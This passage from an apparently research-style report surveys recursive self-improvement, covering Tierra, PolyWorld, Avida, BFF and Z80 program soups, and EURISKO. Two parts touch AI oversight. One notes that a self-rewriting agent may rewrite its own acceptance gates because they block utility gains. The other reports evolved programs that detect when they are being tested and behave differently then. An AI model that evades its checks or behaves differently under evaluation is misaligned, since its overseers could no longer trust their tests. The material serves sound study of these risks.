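The general result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent is guaranteed to learn from enough data, whatever the source, if and only if the set of all classifiers it could reach by rewriting itself has a finite VC dimension. To prove that the dimension can grow forever, they assume a utility function that includes a bonus for greater capacity. Without the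 bonus, endless growth is still possible unless something prevents it. As they acknowledge, modern neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case results suggest, so an agent without the guarantee may still be able to learn.

One proposed safeguard requires every change to meet two conditions. First, capacity must stay within a limit set before the agent sees the validation data, a separate set of examples for testing changes. Second, the new version must beat the old one on those data by a margin large enough to rule out luck. With a capacity limit of 20, 10,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.096 if an unspecified constant in the formula is set to 1. The agent must add to this the smallest true gain it will accept.

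With high probability, every accepted change is then a real improvement, but the number of changes is limited. If the error rate starts at 0.30, the best achievable rate is 0.10, and each change must reduce it by at least 0.02, the agent can accept at most ten changes. To improve further, it would need a higher capacity limit and more data to justify it.

The safeguard works only while the gates stay in place. An agent that can rewrite everything can also rewrite the gates, and it may have reason to, since they block changes that would raise its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to pass a similar gate, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. The first two options leave part of the acceptance rule permanently with the designer, and the third still requires the designer to write the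 first gate.

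## Digital ecosystems in which survival is the only test

Every model in the previous section requires someone to specify a goal in advance. Before he posted his question on SL4, Mahoney had asked another mailing list, on artificial general intelligence, what the simplest system capable of recursive self-improvement would be and how much time, memory and algorithmic complexity it would take. The system did not need human-level intelligence. He suggested Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of one computer memory, as a simplified setting. A species of program there would have a single objective, to reproduce and acquire computing resources as fast as possible.

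Mahoney imagined that a program could either make intelligent changes to its copies, as a programmer would, or flip bits at random and reproduce faster to make up for the many copies this spoiled. He compared these strategies with the slow reproduction of humans and the fast reproduction of bacteria, and thought that both could work. He also argued that no agent can predict a system of greater algorithmic complexity than its own, so self-improvement has to proceed by experiment. He concluded that recursive self-improvement "is an evolutionary algorithm". A world of competing programs could therefore settle this report's question without settling the one on SL4, where he wanted each parent to make the fitness decisions for its own children.

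### From Core War to programs that evolve

In the ordinary game of Core War, people write the programs, and lately language models do too. According to Coding Horror's *Core War*, a program may try to ruin its rival's instructions, repair its own damage, or move out of the way. A program loses when the simulator reaches one of its instructions and cannot execute it.

Core War programs can copy themselves, but they are badly suited to evolution. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, attributes much of this to their programming language. Some versions have only ten operations, but most operations take one or two numbers, each of which can be interpreted in four ways, so there are about 10^11 different instructions. In conventional machine languages like this one, almost every random change breaks the program.

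Around 1990, Steen Rasmussen and colleagues introduced random change into a memory of this kind in a system called Coreworld. It produced cooperating clusters of instructions but no lasting line of complex programs. Ray noted that such worlds also leave a program's code unprotected, so structures destroy one another on contact.

### How Tierra works

Ray designed Tierra to avoid both problems. It runs on a simulated computer whose memory, called the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. The language has 32 five-bit instructions, none of which contains a number. A program that needs a number builds it by flipping and shifting bits in its processor.

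Programs also refer to places in memory by pattern instead of by address. Two of the 32 instructions serve only as the marks 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0 0 0 1 goes to the nearest place marked with the complementary pattern, 1 1 1 0. Code can therefore still work after it moves to another part of memory.

Ray seeded the soup with one handwritten program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". (In later experiments by other researchers, self-replicators arose from random code.) The ancestor finds the marks at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a memory block of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and divides, which gives the copy its own processor. Making the first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and making each later one takes 813. Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator and gave it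 no ability except copying.

Three further mechanisms determine which programs spread:

- **Memory.** Only the owner of a block can write in it, but any program can read the code there or even execute it.
- **Processor time.** A "slicer" gives each program a turn. Turns of equal length favour short programs, while turns proportional to a program's length favour neither short nor long ones. Ray could also set the turns to favour long programs.
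- **Death.** When the soup is about 80% full, a "reaper" begins to kill the program at the top of a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom. A program can move up when it makes an error and down when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions, so faulty programs tend to die early and old ones die eventually.

The system introduces mutations by flipping about one random bit in the soup for every 10,000 instructions executed, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also introduces them by making instructions misfire occasionally, so the instruction that adds one sometimes adds zero or two.

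In Tierra, random errors produce the changes, and competition for memory and processor time determines which ones last. The reaper's error count is the closest thing to a designer's score, but it only penalises faulty execution. Ray measures the programs as an observer, using a separate routine that saves new types to disk for later study.

### Parasites and defences

The simplest parasite Ray describes arises from a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks its copying routine with 1 1 0 0 and its end with 1 1 1 0. If a mutation changes the third digit of the copying routine's marker from 0 to 1, the program reads that marker as its end. It then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces a child without a copying routine.

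The child cannot reproduce alone. But if an ancestor lies close enough, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, the child finds the ancestor's copying routine and runs it to copy itself. In a world that favours short programs, it then outcompetes its host. When hosts become scarce, these parasites fail to find a copying routine, accumulate errors and die, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

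Parasites appear within the first few million executed instructions. Over about a billion, Ray observed a series of further adaptations.

| Length | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that can persist alongside the resistant type |
| 80 | "Hyper-parasite" that captures a parasite's processor and makes it copy the hyper-parasite's code |
| 61 | Cooperative type that can copy itself only next to similar programs |
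| 27 | Cheat that sits between cooperating programs and captures the processor as it passes from one to the other |

Ray designed none of these strategies. To test whether parasites affect diversity, he also ran the system with mutation switched off, starting with hosts of twenty different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, sixteen remained, including the parasite.

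Another run produced a technique that human programmers also use. The ancestor copies one instruction per pass through its copying loop, then checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start. After the run had executed 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions per pass, so it needed only one check and one jump for every three. It used six processor steps per copied instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten.

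### Where Tierra stopped

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports that when the slicer favoured short programs, different runs shortened them to 22, 27 or 30 instructions and got no further even with much more time. The 22-instruction program copied itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor.

In a limited sense, this improved the process of improvement itself. Faster copying produces more offspring for selection to act on in the same processor time, and mutations during copying are one source of new types. But mutations increase less than copying speed does, because a shorter program has fewer instructions to mutate. The ancestor copies 80 instructions in 839 steps and the short program copies 22 in 146, so at a fixed error rate per copied instruction, copying errors arise only about 1.6 times as often per step. This source of improvement ends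 once a program can't get any shorter.

When Ray gave programs turns in proportion to their length, they stayed at 80-odd instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million executed instructions, programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. In his longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, programs never moved on to a substantially larger size range. When he favoured long programs outright, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

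However, length is a poor guide to a program's complexity. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* measured the complexity of programs from a run that favoured neither short nor long ones, and found that they had grown longer without becoming more complex. In Standish's *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, extremely simple programs evolved when nothing offset the extra work of copying a longer program.

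Other worlds have not stalled in this way. In Geb, an artificial world, agents have neural networks and selection is approximately natural. Channon calls it the first artificial-life system to qualify as open-ended under a standard set of measures of evolutionary activity, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*. Channon varied the size of the world and the limit on neurons per agent, and concluded that the complexity of the most complex individual can keep rising as both increase. Some plateaus may therefore result from small worlds rather than from survival selection itself. But an experiment with another world of neural networks showed that a more complex agent need not be more capable.

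### PolyWorld with and without natural selection

Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld contains simulated animals that see a row of pixels and can move, turn, eat, mate, attack, light up and focus their vision. Their actions use energy, which they regain by eating food or one another. A neural network controls each animal, and its connections change as the animal learns. The genome specifies the network's structure. It also specifies the mutation rate and the number of points at which two parents' genomes cross over, so part of the process that produces new genomes can itself evolve.

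Earlier versions of the simulator could use a rough fitness formula to help decide which animals died or bred when the population reached its upper or lower limit. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) removed the formula's influence. Instead, every action costs more energy when the population is large and less when it is small, and the simulator may extend lifespans if numbers fall too low. These rules help the population survive without ranking its members.

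They then asked how much of any rise in neural complexity was due to natural selection. They ran the world normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. In a second run from the same starting point, the simulator forced births and deaths at the same times but chose at random which animals bred and which died. The two populations were therefore the same size throughout and had comparable amounts of mutation, but in the second run an animal's behaviour had no effect on whether it lived or bred. They made ten such pairs of runs, with each run lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

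Their measure of complexity compares the activity of the whole network with that of its parts:

C = H(all neurons) − Σ H(each neuron, given all the others).

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe what the neurons do. Three neurons that switch on and off independently at random have 3 bits of entropy, but each bit belongs to a single neuron, so C is 0. If all three copy the same coin toss, H is 1 bit and each neuron can be predicted from the others, so C is 1. If two neurons follow separate coin tosses and the third is on only when they differ, H is 2 bits and any neuron can still be predicted from the other two, so C is 2. C is higher in networks whose parts do different things but remain connected.

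For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with natural selection than without it. The first animals could not sustain their numbers, so they had to adapt or die out. Then the runs with selection levelled off, and the runs without it overtook them at around step 7,000. By the end, average complexity was about 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without it.

Yaeger and colleagues attribute the plateau to the spread of a "good enough" solution that most changes would make worse. Seven of the ten normal runs stayed near that level, while three rose again after step 20,000. The random runs also levelled off, but only because their genomes had become an even mixture of ones and zeros.

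The less complex animals were more capable. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) reports that by about step 4,000 the animals in the normal runs had mostly settled in the two patches where food grew, in nearly the ideal proportions. The animals in the random runs, which had no selection, never did. An experimenter who measured only complexity would have concluded that removing selection made the animals more intelligent.

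Yaeger also tried using complexity as a fitness function, breeding the animals with the highest scores. Complexity reached about 0.9, but most of the animals came to spin in small circles and ignore food. Some later behaved in more varied ways but still did not seek food. The measure had previously only described animals that had already died, so it did not affect how they evolved. Using it to choose which animals bred favoured behaviour that would have been nearly useless to an animal that had to feed itself.

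### What Avida pays for

In Tierra, a program gains nothing from solving a problem unless the solution helps it copy itself or take resources from others. Avida also rewards programs directly for solving problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a difficult ability evolves, varying which simpler abilities were rewarded.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size. Copying introduced a wrong instruction 0.25% of the time. Each copy also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one.

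Programs could read 32-bit strings and output an answer. A program received more processor time if its answer was exactly right for one of nine logic functions. The hardest function was EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings match and 0 wherever they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs' language had only one logic operation, NAND, which outputs 0 only where both inputs are 1. A program had to combine at least five NANDs to compute EQU.

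Performing one of the easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. A program could earn the reward for each function only once in its life, but the rewards for different functions multiplied together. A program that performed all nine ran 2^25 (about 33.6 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
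|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no single function or pair was essential. Chance could explain the difference between 46% and 34%, but it could not plausibly explain the result in the last row. Those populations also tried more kinds of program on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million.

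The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. The reward was large, but programs got nothing for logic until they computed EQU perfectly, so selection mostly improved copying, as it had in Tierra.

In the successful populations, EQU evolved from earlier abilities. The parents of the first programs to perform it could already perform four to eight of the simpler functions. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the first such program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

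The same population shows why keeping a harmful mutation can help. One mutation destroyed a program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Survival selection had left the weaker program a chance to reproduce before it died.

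The reward also mattered when EQU first appeared. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful without the reward, usually because it damaged other functions or slowed copying. If a new ability brings no reward, selection for survival can therefore eliminate it as soon as it arises.

*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1950s experiment in which Nils Aall Barricelli let numbers reproduce along a row of 512 memory cells. Groups of numbers formed that could reproduce only together, and parasites appeared, but worlds with one uniform set of rules did not keep evolving indefinitely. Barricelli wrote that "we must give the genes some toy bricks to play with". He made groups that competed for the same place play a game called TacTix. Each group's numbers encoded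 its strategy, and the winner earned the right to reproduce. Their play improved over the generations.

Selection by survival can produce inventions that the designer did not foresee, even without a score, but it develops problem-solving only as far as problem-solving helps programs reproduce. In Avida, it helps because the designer rewards correct answers. PolyWorld comes closer to Mahoney's terms, because an animal that finds food can eat it and no one scores how it searched. But most of its populations stopped improving once they could forage well enough. Ability would keep rising in such a world only if greater ability kept bringing in more food, and so far that has depended on how the designer built the world.

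## Random programs that come to copy themselves, and the languages that allow it

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-replicator that a person wrote. Survival selection cannot begin until something copies itself, so they don't show whether a closed system could produce its first self-replicator without help. *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs* (Koza, 1994) described programs that arose from a "primordial ooze" of simple computational elements, reproduced, and then improved through evolution. Thirty years later, researchers at Google produced self-replicators from little more than random bytes and a way to run them.

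### The BFF experiment

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues ran most of their experiments in BFF, a dialect of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A BFF program is a row of bytes called a tape. Its instructions read and write bytes on that same tape, at positions marked by two movable heads, so a program can overwrite its own code while it runs.

| Instruction | Effect |
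|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | Move head 0 one place left or right |
| `{` and `}` | Move head 1 one place left or right |
| `-` and `+` | Subtract 1 from the byte at head 0, or add 1 to it |
| `.` | Copy the byte at head 0 to head 1 |
| `,` | Copy the byte at head 1 to head 0 |
| `[` | If the byte at head 0 is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the byte at head 0 is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

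Of the 256 values a byte can take, 10 are instructions, and the other 246 do nothing when the interpreter reaches them. The run ends at an unmatched bracket or after 8,192 steps.

The soup holds 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The simulator picks two programs at random, joins them into one 128-byte tape, and runs it from the first byte. It then cuts the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup. Nothing scores the programs, and no instruction copies more than one byte. A random program contains only 2.5 instructions on average, so most early interactions do little. Background mutation changes a few bytes in most experiments, but self-replicators arose without it too.

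One self-replicator that emerged is a palindrome, a program that reads the same in both directions. Near its start is the loop `[{.>]`, and near its end is the mirror image of that loop. When this program comes first in a pair, it works as follows:

1. Both heads start at position 0, the program's first byte.
2. The instruction `{` moves head 1 one place left. The tape wraps around, so head 1 lands on position 127, the last byte of the partner.
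3. The instruction `.` copies the byte at position 0 to position 127.
4. The instruction `>` moves head 0 to position 1.
5. The byte there is not zero, so `]` sends the program back to the start of the loop.

The next pass copies byte 1 to position 126, the one after that byte 2 to position 125, and the 64th byte 63 to position 64. The partner now holds the program backwards, which for a palindrome is an exact copy. This takes roughly 300 steps. The loop keeps running afterwards, but it only writes bytes over identical bytes. A zero in the unused middle of the program would end this inner loop early, so an outer loop subtracts 1 from the zero, turning it into 255, and restarts the inner loop.

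To detect a takeover without reading every program, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defined a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − compressed size per byte, both in bits.

The measure is the Shannon entropy minus the compressed size, both in bits per byte. Shannon entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs. The compressed size also depends on the order of the bytes, and it is used in place of Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute exactly. In a random soup, all 256 values are about equally common, so the entropy is about 8 bits. A compressor cannot shrink such a soup, so the measure is about 0. If the soup is filled with copies of a single program whose 64 bytes are all different, the entropy is 6 bits, because 64 is 2^6. That soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 6. A soup made of one repeated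 byte has an entropy of 0 and also scores 0. The measure is therefore high when long sequences repeat, and it is used only to observe the soup.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, high-order entropy jumped within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing, which marks a takeover. Two shorter experiments tested whether the random starting soup had already contained a self-replicator. Only 3 of 1,000 short runs showed the jump, compared with 22% when the researchers put a working self-replicator in the starting soup. So self-replicators usually appeared later, and one already in the soup did not always spread quickly.

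### Finding a self-replicator and spreading one

A public summary of a 2025 talk by Agüera y Arcas, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), makes a stronger claim about these soups. According to the summary, digital life of this kind evolves by symbiogenesis, in which small replicating entities merge into bigger and bigger ones, rather than by random mutation and selection, as Darwinian theory usually presumes. If that were how self-replicators first arose, letting programs interact should be a much better way to find them than trying programs at random.

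Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BFF*. Versari and co-author Agüera y Arcas had both worked on the original experiment. High-order entropy rises only once a self-replicator has taken over, so the team built a detector that can recognise a single one. It runs a program next to random bytes, takes whatever ends up in the second half of the tape, runs that next to new random bytes, and continues for five rounds. It does this in several independent chains and compares the results. A program counts as a self-replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come through consistently.

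In BFF, the first self-replicator appeared after an average of about 2.5 million interactions over 100 runs. Each interaction can change two programs, so this amounts to testing about 5 million programs. The team then replaced the interactions with two kinds of random search. One generated a completely new program each time, while the other changed each byte of an existing program with a probability of 1%, close to the rate at which BFF changes bytes before a takeover.

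| Where the random bytes come from | Tests needed with new programs | Tests needed with 1% of bytes changed |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| Frequencies that BFF writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other bytes | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

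With all values equally likely, trying new programs took 5.8 times as many tests as BFF. With the frequencies that BFF itself produces, it took about a third as many tests as BFF. The two frequency distributions that the researchers designed did better still, by factors of 11 and 53. (The paper gives the last factor as 25, which roughly fits the number of interactions instead of the number of programs tested.)

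These adjustments work because making half of the bytes instructions gives a program about 32 of them, and the value 64 helps place the two heads 64 positions apart. The heads then start at the same point in each program and need no further alignment.

Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, had already found a similar effect in Avida. They tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 self-replicators. They then generated another billion programs, drawing each instruction as often as it occurred in those 58, and found 14,495 self-replicators. Some of this tuning can also happen in a soup without outside intervention. In Amoeba, which Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) studied in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, some instructions first become more common than others. Short building blocks then spread through memory,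 and some combine into self-replicators. Byte frequencies in BFF seem to shift in a similarly useful way, since random search is 17 times faster with the bytes BFF writes before a takeover than with uniform bytes.

Random search beats BFF only when it uses one of the two designed distributions, which draw on a person's knowledge of the language. It wins narrowly with the first and by a factor of five with the second. The second column of the table shows how much that knowledge matters. When random search changes only 1% of the bytes at a time and all values are equally likely, it needs 88 times as many tests as BFF. Even with BFF's own frequencies, it needs almost four times as many. Interaction is therefore a reasonable way to search when nobody knows which bytes are useful, but a small hint about the language makes plain random search better. This supports the paper's conclusion that interaction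 in BFF is "not an unusually powerful search operator".

However, interaction between programs can spread a self-replicator once it appears, which random search cannot do. Finding a self-replicator may also take less time than spreading it. A soup of the original size runs five million tests in about 38 epochs, yet 60% of the original runs had not changed state after 16,000 epochs. Presumably many early self-replicators die out before they become common. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different dialects of BFF, although Knierim and colleagues got very similar results in several dialects.

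They also directly tested the claim about merging. They defined a merger as copying two or more neighbouring bytes together for the first time. They then cancelled any interaction that would create a merger built from too many layers of earlier mergers or from too many separate sources. Self-replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under the tightest limits. Even when they banned all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, 40% of runs produced a self-replicator within 50 million epochs.

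The first self-replicators therefore do not depend on layers of merging. Limiting mergers did stop them from taking over, but perhaps only because the rule can cancel the interaction in which a new self-replicator first copies itself. It can do so because that interaction copies a run of bytes that have never been copied together. These tests also provide little evidence about whether merging matters later, once self-replicators are common.

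None of this makes the programs more intelligent. A BFF program lasts if it copies itself over its neighbours and they don't overwrite it, and it can do this without solving any other problem.

### Self-replicators that also do arithmetic

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson et al., 2026) adds problems for the programs in such a world to solve. Each program starts as 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The 524,288 programs are divided among 32 grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate. The easiest polynomials are linear, such as n + 1 and 2n, and the hardest are cubic, such as n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so programs must multiply by repeated addition.

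In each epoch, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The simulator then picks programs and tests them on three values of n between 0 and 15. A program that gets any answer wrong has a 0.3 probability of interacting with a partner. For a program that gets all three right, the probability rises to 1, less a small penalty for running time:

p = 1 − 0.3 × (steps taken / 512).

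A correct program that takes 55 steps therefore has a probability of about 0.97 of interacting, more than three times that of a program that fails. Its partner is a neighbour in the same niche 95% of the time, and otherwise a random program from the whole population. As in BFF, the simulator joins the two programs, runs them and splits them again.

The designers chose the polynomials and rewarded correct answers with more interactions, so the experiment has an external fitness function and fails Mahoney's test, as Avida does. Unlike Avida's reward, this one does not help a program copy itself. A program that calculates perfectly but cannot copy itself gets more interactions, but they do not spread its code.

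The first self-replicators to spread were long chains of paired instructions. In each pair, one instruction loaded two bytes into the processor and the other pushed them onto the partner's half of the tape. Because the chains had no loop, they filled all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic. As these programs spread, they displaced some that could calculate, and the number of solved polynomials fell.

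Compact self-replicators then replaced them. The Z80's LDIR instruction copies a block of memory. A program can set the destination and run LDIR in four bytes, which leaves 28 for other code. The number of solved polynomials began to grow only after these programs had spread.

In another set of runs, Cicala and colleagues removed the tests, so every program they picked went on to interact. Compact self-replicators still took over, but more slowly. Without tests, they have an advantage because they survive mutation better. A random change to one byte hits a four-byte copying routine only one time in eight, but it always hits the bulky version's routine, which takes up the whole program. With the tests, a compact program can also use its spare bytes to earn more interactions.

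This comes close to a process improving its own means of improvement. A program's copying code determines how reliably it passes on its other abilities and how much room they have to grow, and here that code changed in a way that made later gains possible. But the simulator still mutated programs at a fixed rate, and the designer's tests still determined which calculations earned rewards.

Populations that worked on a hard polynomial in isolation failed to solve it. Cicala and colleagues gave the entire population, 32 times the size of a niche, one polynomial at a time. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest. Partial credit for answers close to the right one made no significant difference. With 32 niches and no contact between them, programs never solved anything beyond the linear polynomials, but too much contact also hindered progress on the harder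 ones.

When niches have occasional contact, a program that solves an easy polynomial can move into another niche and become the starting point for solving a harder one. The researchers traced which niches had most recently supplied the ancestors of successful programs, and used a common route to build a fixed sequence of tasks. That sequence, which began with 2n and then n² + n, worked much better on quadratic and cubic polynomials than a more obvious one that began with n, n² and n³. A person had chosen every task, but nobody had put them in a useful order in advance.

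Programs that had to evolve their own copying used some of their 32 bytes for it. In a control experiment, the simulator copied the programs, so they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic.

| Polynomials | Runs that solved a given one, with evolved copying | With built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | More than 96% on average |
| Cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Evolved copying led to solutions by more varied routes, and a higher mutation rate did not explain the difference. But this variety did not make up for the lost space and the copying errors. Building the copying in is therefore the better choice for getting capable programs as soon as possible, while leaving it out tests whether inheritance and selection can start without a designer.

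The running-time penalty also led some programs to evolve to stop early or skip copying only when the simulator was testing them, which matters for any experiment that tests its agents. These programs relied on a register called D, which the simulator sets to n during a test and to zero during an interaction. Because n is non-zero 15 times out of 16, D usually differs between the two. In two of the programs that the researchers took apart, the same pair of bytes serves as part of an address during a test and as the LDIR instruction during an interaction. The shortcut does no harm here, since the programs still calculate the right answers, but it arose by mutation in 32 bytes of code under only a mild penalty for slowness.

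### What the language has to allow

Mahoney suggested that agents could edit their own code in a simplified language. One candidate is SUBLEQ, which can express every computation with a single instruction, "subtract and branch if the result is less than or equal to zero". According to Nautilus' *In the Beginning There Was Computation*, even the smallest language must be able to change its environment in a way that later instructions can detect, and to respond differently depending on what it finds there. SUBLEQ's instruction does both.

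But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have not seen self-replicators arise in SUBLEQ. They wrote some by hand, but the shortest was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a variant of the language. Copying is awkward when a program can only subtract. If cell x contains 7 and cells y and t contain 0, a program can copy the 7 into y by subtracting x from t, which leaves −7 in t, and then subtracting t from y, which leaves 7 in y. Its instructions contain fixed addresses, so to copy the next cell with the same loop, it must first edit the addresses in its own code.

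Any three numbers form an instruction in SUBLEQ, so random changes are not the main obstacle. The length of the self-replicator is a more likely one. In the dialect of BFF that Knierim and colleagues mainly used, a minimal copying program is four bytes long. A particular sequence of four bytes comes up by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a particular sequence of 25 bytes about once in 10^60.

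These odds exaggerate the difficulty, because many different sequences may do the same job. Adami and LaBar therefore measure how much information a self-replicator needs instead of how long it is. If a language has D symbols and a fraction P of all programs of some length can replicate, the information content I is given by

P = D^(−I).

Avida has 26 instructions, and its standard handwritten self-replicator is 15 instructions long. Among random programs of that length, 58 in a billion replicate, which gives an I of about 5.1 instructions. If all 15 instructions had to be exactly right, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find the self-replicator. The same formula gives about 3.1 bytes for BFF, where one in 29 million random programs replicates. Avida's designers had assumed that nobody would ever find a self-replicator by chance.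 *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) points out that the density of self-replicators depends on the instruction set, and that random programs in Avida's current set do include some. No self-replicator has yet turned up by chance in SUBLEQ, though a much longer search might find one.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) shows that universal computation is not enough for self-replication. It describes a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule, in which small computing heads move along the row and write as they go. Each head can carry out any computation, but it halts when it meets another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. Because no head can pass anything to another or make a new one, the paper proves that nothing in this automaton can produce an endless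 series of active copies of itself.

Cicala and colleagues also ran the opposite test in the Z80 experiments, removing the most convenient way to copy. They disabled LDIR and two related instructions but left LDD, which copies one byte at a time. Programs then evolved an explicit loop around LDD. The version they tested needs 11 bytes, which leaves 21 for arithmetic. It took over much more slowly than LDIR had, and did so consistently only when the polynomials were in place. Without them, the bulky self-replicators were still common after ten million epochs. Compact copying therefore does not depend on LDIR. However, the loop evolved in a population that could already copy itself, which is much easier than arising from random bytes, so the result does not show that an 11-byte self-replicator would be short enough to start the process.

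In most programming languages, a search would fail for the same reason that Core War programs evolve badly, which *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* calls "brittleness". Tierra avoids this problem with a small instruction set, and the newer systems avoid it in other ways. Most byte values in BFF do nothing. The Z80 simulator wraps every address to fit the 64 bytes of memory, so a wild jump or a misplaced write lands on the tape instead of causing a crash.

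Changed programs need to keep running, but some also need to do something new. A language in which no change had any effect would meet only the first requirement. In an extended run with 64 niches, Cicala and colleagues found a 32-byte program that copies itself and calculates n⁶ + n² + n. It multiplies by n five times, adding 1 after the third and fourth multiplications. For n = 2, it goes from 2 to 4, 8, 17, 35 and 70, which is 64 + 4 + 2. When the researchers changed one byte by hand, the program made 13 multiplications and calculated a polynomial of degree 14. This calculation was as orderly as the original, though its answer would not be rewarded in its niche.

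A short self-replicator may be unable to evolve new abilities if it cannot take on more code. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every Avida program of eight instructions, almost 209 billion of them, and found 914 that replicate. No program of seven instructions does. The 914 fall into two families that use different instructions for moving around in their code. The researchers then evolved ten populations from each of the 914, rewarding programs that performed logic functions. Almost all of the 914 came to reproduce faster, but only one family evolved the ability to perform any of the functions, and its programs also grew longer. The kind of self-replicator that appears first can therefore limit what its descendants can do.

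The details of the language may matter less once evolution is under way. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) reports, based on earlier work, that digital evolution is "surprisingly robust to poor design decisions". Its own experiments changed the instruction sets of programs that could already replicate, so they did not test how the first replicator arises.

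All of these worlds also provide machinery that the programs never have to build. Cotler and colleagues note that a program in a soup copies only its description, while the interpreter supplies the machinery that turns the description into a working program. A designer can choose how much the language provides. Adami and LaBar imagine a language in which one letter means "replicate the entire sequence it is in", where self-replicators would appear almost immediately. SUBLEQ provides far less. Neither language contains a fitness function, but the choice between them largely determines whether selection ever begins. In Mahoney's proposal, the designer also chooses the language, and therefore how hard it is for an agent to copy or improve itself.

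## Programs that decide for themselves which changes to keep

In the soups of random programs, the world determined which programs lasted, but Mahoney wanted the parent to decide. Since the late 1970s, researchers had been building programs that judge their own changes. These programs keep a change based on an internal score or a record of past reward, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof.

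### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, first built the Automated Mathematician (AM). He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM changed and combined its concepts and used other heuristics to score the results. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%.

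Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit arithmetic, and that AM had no way to get new ones. In its successor, EURISKO, he stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that heuristics could work on heuristics.

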